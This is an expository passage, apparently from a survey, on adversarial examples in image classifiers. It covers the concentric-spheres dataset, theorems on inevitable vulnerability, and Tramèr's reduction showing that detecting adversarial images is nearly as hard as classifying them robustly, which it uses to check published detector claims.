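Other researchers have since tested their own ideas on the dataset. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) says that the spheres are hard for standard networks, but argues that a method suited to the geometry gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of training data. The method uses the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while an inner and an outer point are about 1.64 apart and two outer points about 1.84. If we link all pairs whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41, a new inner point is linked to all the inner training points and a new outer point to no training points. A small perturbation changes the distances too little to alter this pattern.

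The best possible result on this dataset is known, so defences can also be measured against it. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) does this in a thought experiment, comparing its own method's guarantee with the optimum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. The method reaches its target error rate under attack, but only for perturbations smaller than the optimum.

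A failure on the spheres can also have a specific cause in the network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network on two concentric spheres, then moved each training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere. The network misclassified every moved point. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to networks that rely on a point's direction instead of its distance from the origin.

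The failure is easy to explain for a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Multiplying the network's input by 1.3 multiplies its score by 1.3, so the sign of the score stays the same. The network therefore gives a point and its counterpart on the other sphere the same label, although their correct labels differ. A bias in the output layer breaks this proportionality. Bachmann and colleagues proved that the failure occurs in infinitely wide networks, and showed in theory and in experiments that a large enough output bias removes it. They also found that the failure disappears beyond a critical number of training points.

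These errors occur when a point moves to the other sphere, which changes its correct label, but the network keeps its answer. The manifold attack finds a different kind of error, in which the correct label stays the same but the network changes its answer. A larger output bias fixed the first failure, but Bachmann and colleagues do not claim that it fixes the second. Because a method can remove one failure and leave the other, anyone who tests a defence on this dataset has to record which of the two went away.

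## How far a counterexample carries beyond its own dataset

The premise that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold covers every dataset, so one network with adversarial examples on the data manifold disproves it. A network trained on the spheres has such examples. This does not refute the narrower claim that adversarial examples of photographs lie off the manifold of photographs, and someone proposing a purification defence can still rely on that claim.

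But the narrower claim needs its own evidence. The usual argument for the premise is that a network is trained only on points on the manifold, so nothing constrains its outputs elsewhere. The same argument applies to the spheres, where its conclusion is false. Anyone who believes the conclusion holds for photographs has to identify a relevant difference between them and the spheres, or find out by experiment where the adversarial examples of photographs lie.

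An explanation is useful if it accounts for many adversarial examples, but a defence that removes one cause works only if that cause accounts for nearly all the adversarial examples within the budget, because the attacker will look for the rest.

### When the premise and the method come apart

A method can work even if the premise behind it is false. Adversarial training grew out of the premise that the loss is linear. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst permitted perturbation in a single step, and training on FGSM examples would be training on the worst case. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, recount that this training stopped FGSM but soon failed against attacks that take several steps. Adversarial training held up once PGD replaced FGSM, the part of the method that depended on linearity.

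Conversely, a premise can have good evidence behind it and still lead to a weak defence. If fragile features cause adversarial examples, removing those features from the training images should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild CIFAR-10 images in this way, and the table shows how well networks trained on those images withstood ℓ2 attacks.

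| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, rebuilt images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images raised the figure from 4.49% to 48.20%, which is good evidence that the data matter. As a defence, though, this is much worse than adversarial training, and rebuilding the images requires adversarial training first. Ilyas and colleagues could only approximate the removal of the features that the robust network ignores, because they had no direct access to those features.

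Constructed cases can also count against methods that work in practice. Randomised smoothing classifies an input by adding normal noise to many copies of it and taking the most common answer. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* describes a simple task on which this method fails. The data fill two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A classifier that outputs −1 inside the left disc and +1 everywhere else makes no mistakes on the data. But when noise with standard deviation σ is added to the centre of the left disc, the result stays inside that disc with probability 1 − e^(−1/(2σ²)), which is less than one half once σ exceeds about 0.85. Above that value, the smoothed classifier outputs +1 everywhere and gets half of the data wrong.

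The same paper reports that smoothing scales to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and outperforms earlier provable defences against ℓ2 attacks. This doesn't contradict the counterexample, which requires noise almost as wide as the disc and a classifier that assigns all the empty space to one class. The counterexample refutes the claim that smoothing preserves the accuracy of every classifier, so anyone who uses smoothing on images has to check that it preserves accuracy there.

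Success on a constructed dataset generalises no further than failure does. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* proves that its distance-based method tells the two spheres apart almost perfectly for perturbations up to (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375 when R = 1.3. A learned classifier can therefore be robust on this dataset. But the proof depends on the distances between random points in high dimensions, and the result does not survive a small change of method. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails on the outer sphere, because outer points are usually closer to inner points than to each other.

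On handwritten digits, the evidence for the same method is much weaker. Gradients through it took too much computation, so the researchers attacked it with images they had made to fool a different network, which they had trained against PGD. The distance-based method did better than that network at large perturbations, but the attack was designed for the other network, and the researchers concede that a stronger attack might lower the result.

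### The sphere result on handwritten digits

On the spheres, a classifier's error rate limits how far away its errors can be. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any such limit could hold for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Because nobody knows the exact distribution of such images, they looked for a set of images that contains 1% of the data and is as far as possible from the rest, rather than trying to prove a theorem.

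On a sphere the best such set is a cap, which a flat cut removes, so the researchers tried flat cuts through the space of MNIST images. The direction of the cut doesn't matter on a sphere, but it matters a lot on MNIST, where about 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation. They cut across the direction in which the images vary most, placed the cut so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it, and measured the average ℓ2 distance from the test images to the set beyond the cut. The table compares this set with a cut across a direction of low variance and with the errors of two trained networks.

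| Error set | μ(E) | d(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a cut across the direction of most variation | 0.01 | 6.59 |
| Beyond a cut across a direction of little variation | 0.0001 | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.007 | 1.3 |
| Errors of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 0.014 | 5.0 |

Any theorem for MNIST that covered all classifiers would have to allow an average distance of at least 6.59 at an error rate of 1%. The ordinary network's errors are about five times closer than that, so its error rate does not explain why they are so close. The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors on unaltered images, yet its errors are almost four times as far away. On the spheres, by contrast, the trained networks were already close to the limit, so they could gain much distance only by reducing their error rate.

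This weakens the case against the older premises. Gilmer and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples need not come from a flaw in the model or its training, but such a flaw could explain the large gap between 1.3 and 6.59 for the ordinary MNIST network.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, no real classifier's errors are exactly the images beyond a flat cut, so a theorem restricted to the errors that trained networks actually make might give a tighter limit. Second, the networks' distances were measured using attacks that may miss the nearest error, and Gilmer and colleagues expect the true figure for the adversarially trained network to be somewhat below 5.0.

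### Theorems about every classifier

The sphere theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, but other theorems cover even classifiers with perfect accuracy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved one in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (2018), for data that a generative model produces from normally distributed random numbers. Shafahi and colleagues assume nothing about how the data arise, but they do assume a limit on how densely a class can cluster.

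Their simplest case places all the classes on one sphere in n dimensions. Take a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The points with other labels then cover at least half, and by the isoperimetric inequality nearly the whole sphere lies within a short distance ε of them. A point of class c is safe only if it lies outside that neighbourhood. If the density of class c is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, then

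$$\Pr[\text{a point of class } c \text{ is safe}] \;\le\; V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

With n = 500, ε = 0.2 and V = 1, at most 3 points in 100,000 are safe. The theorem does not cover the two concentric spheres, because each class lies on its own sphere.

For images, Shafahi and colleagues work in the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of the class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the share of safe images is at most

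$$U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 1 this is about 0.0003 × U, which is a small limit only if U is not too large. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, in which each of the 3,072 values covers 99.7% of its range. Its density, and so U, would be 1/0.997³⁰⁷², or about 10,000. The formula would then give a limit of about 3, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Real photographs cluster far more than this, so their U would be even larger.

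The same formula applies to ℓ∞ attacks but is even weaker there. At the common budget of 0.031 it gives 5.1 × U. Since U is at least 1, this result is uninformative for every class.

These theorems also define an adversarial example more broadly than usual. The classifier's answer must change within distance ε, but the true class need not stay the same. Suppose that two classes occupy opposite halves of a sphere in 500 dimensions. Nearly every point is close to the boundary between them, so a small step can take it into the other class. A perfect classifier would then change its answer, and the theorems would still count this as an adversarial example.

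The usual assumption is that a small change to a photograph leaves its true class unchanged. If that is right for almost all photographs and a given ε, then the rule that assigns every image its true class is itself a robust classifier at that ε. The theorems cover every classifier, including this one, so either their assumptions fail for photographs or their limits are too weak to matter at that ε. They may still show that such a rule is harder to learn than it seems. Shafahi and colleagues say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. They add that a classifier might escape the theorems by answering "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could then push ordinary images into that category.

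Their experiments help to show which property of the data matters. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable ℓ2 robustness grows by a factor of b. The ℓ2 norm of the image grows by the same factor, so the higher dimension makes no fundamental difference. Adversarially trained networks matched the prediction, withstanding perturbations about twice as large on 56 × 56 images as on the originals, and about four times as large on 112 × 112 images. With ordinary training, however, networks were much easier to attack on the larger images than on the small ones, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

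CIFAR-10 has almost the same dimension as the 56 × 56 digits (3,072 against 3,136) and the same number of classes, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable with either kind of training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs vary in more ways and so cluster less. They did not measure U for either dataset, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The enlarged digits do refute the argument from the sphere theorem that photographs must be vulnerable because they have many pixels.

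### A quick check with random noise

Some of the sphere argument still holds for noisy copies of a single image, rather than a whole dataset. We know the distribution of Gaussian noise exactly, so we don't have to guess the geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) argues that a network's errors under such noise are closely tied to its adversarial examples.

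Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d, and that we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so the network errs with probability

$$p = \Phi(-d/\sigma).$$

If σ = 0.1 and the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then d = 0.1 × 2.326, or about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away from the original. So a network that gets only 1% of these copies wrong can have an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original.

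If the boundary is curved, we can't calculate the distance from the original image this way. But the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution still implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

This gives a way to check a defence that takes little compute. Suppose a paper claims that its defence moved the boundary from 0.23 to 0.5. With a flat boundary, the error rate at σ = 0.1 should fall from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. If it is still near 1%, either the boundary is strongly curved or the claimed distance is wrong, and the second possibility is a good reason to build a better attack. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a network can learn to handle random noise and still have adversarial examples that random noise almost never hits.

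The link between adversarial examples and errors under noise does not identify a cause because, as Ilyas and colleagues object, it leaves the errors under noise unexplained. They expect noise during training to disturb fragile features more than robust ones, which would fit their own account.

### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the linearity premise with linear classifiers that are robust. They attribute adversarial examples to boundaries that separate the data correctly but are tilted so that they lie close to the data.

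In a two-dimensional example, suppose one class sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so the second coordinate is always zero in the data. Every line x₁ + kx₂ = 0 classifies both points correctly, and its distance from each point is 1/√(1 + k²). For k = 0 the distance is 1, and no small perturbation fools the classifier. For k = 10 the distance is just under 0.1, and an attacker can cross the line by changing mainly the second coordinate, whose weight the training data do not constrain. Both classifiers are linear and perfectly accurate, so linearity alone cannot explain why the second is vulnerable.

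The argument from dimension has a similar gap. An ℓ∞ attacker can move a linear score further when there are more pixels, but the score of an ordinary image may grow as well. If we replace each pixel with four copies and give each copy the original pixel's weight, the attacker can move the score four times as far, but the original score is also four times as large.

These counterexamples do not refute a weaker form of the premise. Once a network has weights in unhelpful directions, a linear response lets many tiny changes add up, which explains why the attack is so easy. Ilyas and colleagues object to any stronger form because some adversarial examples violate the network's local linearity, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

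Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to test the premise directly. They trained small networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. The networks' accuracy curves kept crossing, so the researchers could not conclude that linearity causes the loss of accuracy. The networks did differ clearly in their confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers concluded that linearity contributes to this overconfidence.

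Even the result on confidence is open to doubt. Weight decay makes a network's weights smaller, but it does not necessarily make the network less linear. For example, halving every weight of a ReLU network without bias terms lowers its confidence but leaves all its decisions the same. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the final linear layer and no longer required the class probabilities to add up to 1. Accuracy under FGSM was much higher, but FGSM is a single-step attack, and a network can also do well against it by masking its gradients instead of being more robust. Li and colleagues chose this weak attack because they feared a strong one would hide the differences between the networks.

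### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

In their account of boundary tilting, Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples come from overfitting, so better regularisation might remove them. Ilyas and colleagues challenge this with their relabelling experiment, in which a new network trained on perturbed images with seemingly wrong labels still learns to classify ordinary images. If the perturbations reflected only accidents of one network's training, the new network should have learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

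With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the researchers chose the next class in a fixed order as each image's target, so all pictures of one class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible object would then get nearly every unaltered test image wrong, but the new network still got 43.7% right. Goh, who commented on the work, found that robust features leak into the random version but account for only a small amount of the accuracy.

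Nakkiran (2019) challenged the fragile-features account in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that are aberrations of one classifier and do not reflect any property of the data distribution. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images.

This refutes the claim that every adversarial example exploits a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they claim only that adversarial examples can arise from such features, and that a model will remain vulnerable as long as its training does not discourage it from using them. One counterexample cannot refute a claim about what can happen, but it would count against a defence that removed only the fragile features and promised full robustness, because an attacker could exploit the remaining bugs.

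Ilyas and colleagues also use Nakkiran's examples as evidence for their view that transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others, depends on features the networks share. They trained five network architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled standard networks of that architecture, as one would expect if their view is right. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

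The bugs-only images also helped against a rival explanation, which is that the relabelled images work simply because their labels agree with the old network's answers, and enough such points let a new network copy the old one. In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another comment in the same discussion, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the bugs-only images should then work equally well, and they do not. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) thanked the commenters for refining the team's understanding and for exposing parts of the paper that needed to be clearer.

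A constructed dataset can also contain a cause that its designers were not studying. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn built tasks on which robust learning is possible in principle but requires too much computation. They also added a faint signal encoding the correct label to each input, to make ordinary accuracy easy. Ilyas and colleagues observe that such a signal is a fragile feature, so the construction illustrates their account as much as the one about computation. Before using any constructed case against a premise, a reader should check whether a second cause could produce the same result.

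### False premises or weak evaluation

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that false premises could explain why so many defences failed. Athalye and colleagues blame evaluations that relied on masked gradients. The two explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the failure. A false premise can explain why a method leaves a network vulnerable, but not why its authors measured high robust accuracy, since a sound test would have shown low accuracy. Weak evaluation explains the high figure, whether or not the premise was true.

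The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had different premises. Besides thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, they included a detector and a defence that compressed images or rebuilt them from patches. The other two relied on randomness, one by resizing images at random and the other by switching off random units inside the network. The spheres are no evidence against randomness, yet these two defences failed too. All seven masked gradients. Weak evaluation therefore explains more of these cases than the false premises that the spheres expose.

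The 2020 batch is harder to interpret, because most of the researchers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. False premises could explain the failures, since more careful testing would not have made such defences work, but so could poor evaluation, since the researchers' own attacks may still have been too weak. Every defence in the batch failed, so we also cannot use it to tell whether defences with false premises fail more often than others.

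In a better comparison, researchers would sort defences by whether their premises had failed or survived on constructed data before anyone attacked them, and then put the same effort into attacking each one. If premises matter, the defences with refuted premises should lose more of their claimed robustness. If only evaluation matters, a defence's loss should depend on how well its authors had tested it, regardless of its premise.

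For some defences, the spheres could remove the problem of weak evaluation, because researchers do not need an attack to tell whether the quadratic network makes errors there. They could train the network with a defence that changes only the training, such as a limit on singular values, and count the coefficients outside the permitted interval. If any remained outside, the defence would have failed to remove the errors. Gilmer and colleagues did not train the network with any published defence.

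On photographs, the closest substitute is to measure how much of the gain remains after a strong adaptive attack. If a premise is true and the method removes the cause, the defended network should still beat the same network without the defence. Thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy, below the 50% listed in its own paper as the best earlier result. The two figures come from different attacks, but they give no sign that the encoding helped.

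## Asking what else a defence's claim would imply

Some claims are doubtful before anyone builds an attack, because they would imply something that nobody has managed to achieve. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, lists this among the signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong: the approach "seems to yield something much stronger and maybe even false", and the authors never discuss it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) applies this idea to detectors. It proves that, if computation is unlimited, detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, up to a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. Many researchers had turned to detectors because rejecting an adversarial example seemed easier than classifying it correctly.

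### From a detector to a classifier and back

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one function g, which outputs either a label or ⊥, meaning "rejected". For a data point x with true label y, g is robust at distance ε if it outputs y on x itself and either y or ⊥ on every other input within ε of x. The robust accuracy with detection is the share of data points for which g is robust. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would score 100%.

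From g we can build a classifier h that never rejects. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, h works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g outputs a label, output that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose that g is robust at distance ε on x, and that an attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If g outputs a label on x̂, that label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

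$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon.$$

Within that distance g outputs only y or ⊥, so any x′ that g accepts gets the label y. Therefore h's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as g's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

The radius halves because the attacker and the search each use up to half the distance over which g is reliable. On the two concentric spheres, the best classifier withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.15, half the gap between them. A detector that rejects every input whose norm is neither 1 nor 1.3 withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.3, because it doesn't have to assign inputs in the gap to either class. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect k errors can correct k/2.

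The reverse construction turns a classifier h that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for distance ε. The detector labels x̂ with h, then searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ and rejects x̂ if h labels any of them differently. If h is robust on x, it gives everything within ε/2 of x the correct label y, so the detector accepts x. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ up to ε away, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so h labels it y. If h gives x̂ a wrong label, the search finds the disagreement and the detector rejects x̂. However, the detector also rejects unaltered inputs that h classifies correctly but not robustly, so its accuracy on ordinary data may be no higher than the robust accuracy of h.

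### Why a classifier that nobody can run still matters

For photographs, step 2 of the first construction requires an exhaustive search through a region with thousands of dimensions. A gradient-based search may miss the accepted inputs, so nobody can run h reliably. The mere existence of a robust classifier would also be unsurprising, since people easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

Surprisingly, the construction needs no new data or further training. It uses the trained detector as it is and adds only computation when it classifies an input. Anyone who believes the detector's figures must therefore believe that this extra computation would raise robust accuracy to the same level at half the distance.

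Tramèr gives two reasons to doubt that a lack of computation limits robust classifiers. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new images, which suggests that they lack data. Schmidt and colleagues also proved, for a synthetic task, that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. Neither reason is conclusive, and Tramèr says the question is open.

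### Converting a published claim

To convert a detector's results, we need its false-positive rate (the share of ordinary inputs it rejects), its false-negative rate (the share of adversarial inputs it accepts) and the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. Tramèr subtracts the sum of the three from 100%. The sum may count some inputs twice, so the result is a lower bound on what the paper claims.

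Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 4.0. Their classifier misclassified 5% of ordinary images, and the detector had a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 19%. The robust accuracy with detection is then at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at half that perturbation size, ε = 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at ε = 2.0.

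The same detector's result on MNIST is suspicious even without the reduction. It allows ℓ2 perturbations of up to 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. If an unaltered 3 and an unaltered 8 are within 8.9 of each other, the 8 is also an allowed perturbation of the 3. No detector can be robust on both, because it would have to label the same image "8" in one case and not in the other.

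Tramèr converted the claims of 14 published detectors into claims about classifiers, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. The margins varied widely. The detector of Miller, Wang and Kesidis implied a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, where the best classifier had 30%. Another detector implied 7% on ImageNet, where the best classifier had 5%, and a gap that small gives little reason to doubt the claim.

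Such a comparison also depends on when we make it, because classifiers improve. Lee and colleagues (2018) reported results that amount to 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255. Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so these results imply at least 81% at smaller budgets. Tramèr's best classifier had 59% at 10/255. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later gave 66.6% as the best result at 8/255, which was still below the implied 81%.

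The count of 12 out of 14 needs some caution. Tramèr chose detectors partly because their results were easy to convert. He also used the same few adversarially trained classifiers at many budgets, and one trained for ε = 2.0 might do better than 10%. Most importantly, most of the papers had measured only how well their detectors caught certain fixed attacks, and Tramèr read these measurements as claims about all attacks. Anyone who relies on a detector for security has to read them that way too, but a high figure may be accurate only for the weak attacks used in the test.

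Some detectors pass this comparison. Certified defences come with a proof of their robustness on each input, so their figures are sound. One certified detector had 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice these budgets, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%. The close match suggests that, in practice, detection roughly doubles the perturbation budget at which a defence can reach a given robust accuracy.

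### Ten detectors and the traces they looked for

Most detectors rely on the premise that adversarial examples carry a statistical trace. This premise fails on the spheres but might still hold for photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested it on images by attacking ten detectors from seven papers. Three of those papers are also among Tramèr's 14, so his comparison only explains failures that were already known for those three.

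The detectors took four approaches. Three trained a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Three used principal component analysis, which describes an image by its position along a series of directions, ordered from most variation in the data to least. Two compared the distribution of suspect images with that of ordinary ones. The last two checked whether the classifier's answer changed when they blurred the image or switched off random units in the network (dropout).

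Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier as if no detector existed. They then assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, and searched for images that fooled the classifier and that the detector did not flag. On MNIST, their attack on an unprotected network changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.05. Comparing the distances in the table with this baseline shows how much harder each detector made the attack.

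| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra output class for adversarial images | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distance 2.26 |
| A separate network that sees the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distance 2.31 |
| A separate network that sees the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
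| Size of the late principal components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the early components |
| Early principal components alone, as the classifier's input | No separate test | On MNIST, easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | No further attack needed |
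| A test of whether two sets of images have the same distribution | Finds no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No further attack needed |
| Similarity of the last hidden layer to training images of the same class | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; distance 3.81 |
| Disagreement between random dropout runs | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; distance 3.68 on MNIST |
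| Blurring the image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | Succeeds with no increase in distance |

Several detectors did well as long as the attacker ignored them, which shows that images from a particular attack can carry a trace. But an attacker who knows which statistic a detector uses can search for an adversarial example without that trace. Sometimes switching to a different attack was enough to evade detection. The network that monitored the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks such as FGSM, but did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was not designed to evade it.

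Some of the traces were properties of MNIST. Adversarial digits had unusually large late principal components, and Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the images' blank borders. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, so the last 74 of the 784 components, which depend mainly on those pixels, have almost no variance in ordinary images. A typical attack changes the edge pixels slightly, which makes the late components noticeably larger. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and the difference disappeared on them.

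The detector based on hidden layers also worked only on MNIST. It rejects an image if its activations in the last hidden layer are unlike those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the photographs they came from. The two detectors that trained a network on the images themselves also did badly on CIFAR-10, where they had to reject 40% of ordinary photographs to catch 70% of adversarial examples.

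The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break. They conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the re-evaluation in which all thirteen defences failed, included another of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined. This detector rejects an image if its predicted class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the same class. Its reported results implied 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 13/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44%.

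### Limits of the reduction

A detector that fails Tramèr's comparison might still work, because the extra computation might be that powerful. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, stress that the reduction disregards computation. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender who does extra work after seeing the input can resist attackers who defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Computation at test time can therefore help in principle, but the task relies on encryption and allows many correct answers to each question, so it is weak evidence about photographs. They also cite a study by Croce and colleagues in which none of the defences that did extra computation on each input improved on fixed models.

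The reduction also assumes that the detector's claim covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attacker could find in practice. Gluch and colleagues mention a construction that uses digital signatures to resist every efficient attacker, although an attacker with unlimited computation could defeat any classifier on the same task. A detector of that kind could be secure in practice without implying a robust classifier. This possibility does little to support detectors of altered photographs as long as ordinary gradient attacks keep finding examples that evade them.

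Detection might still help against an attacker who cannot see the model and has only a few attempts. The reduction does not rule this out, because it concerns whether a successful perturbation exists, not how many queries it takes to find one. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but had neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker trained a substitute on other data and attacked that. For the detector with an extra output class, 98% of the resulting examples also fooled the real system, at an average distance of 5.3. Without the detector, the attack had the same success rate at a distance of 5.1. With full access, it needed a distance of only 2.05. Hiding the model therefore made the attack much harder, but the detector added only 4% to the distance.

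Zhang and colleagues point out that someone attacking a commercial system can often test altered images through a private account before the real attack. A detector could still be useful if every rejected attempt alerted the operator, but its usefulness would then depend on how the operator responds, which robust accuracy does not measure.

Even when a detector works, its rejections can do harm that the usual measure leaves out. The measure counts rejecting an altered input as a success, however small the change. But if a car's camera rejects a speed-limit sign because of a tiny change, the attacker has still stopped it from reading the sign. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) examined a method with 75.5% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For 99.3% of the test images, the method rejected at least one perturbation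 no larger than 0.02.

Chen and colleagues also turned the reverse construction into a practical detector. They replace the exhaustive search with ten steps of PGD (on CIFAR-10) and reject an input if its label changes during the search. They use a search radius of about 1.4/255, rather than half the budget (4/255), so that the detector rejects only about 5% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right. Against attacks designed for this detector, the best version had 57.1% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method they tested. This implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best at that budget, so the claim is believable.

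Palumbo and colleagues report a higher figure, 73.9% at 8/255, and compare it with the best classifier's 66.6% at the same budget. Given the reduction, a fairer comparison would be with a classifier at 4/255, where the best already had 79%. However, Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly to their defence because, unlike an ordinary detector, it adjusts the model after seeing the test inputs.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

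Researchers still propose detectors based on statistical traces. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise each image in 51 numbers, such as the share of fine detail and the density of edges, and train a small classifier on them. They report detection accuracies between 97.8% and 99.75% on types of attack included in the training data. They cite Tramèr's result that detection is about as hard as robust classification, and take it as a reason to build detectors that are easier to interpret.

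The result is also a reason to convert their claim into one about robust classification. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, 97.8% accuracy means that the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 4.4%. If the classifier also mislabels 5% of ordinary images, its robust accuracy with detection is about 90%. Reaching that figure against every perturbation of CIFAR-10 images up to 8/255 is a much stronger claim than detecting a list of known attacks. It would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, 11 points above the best figure from 2021.

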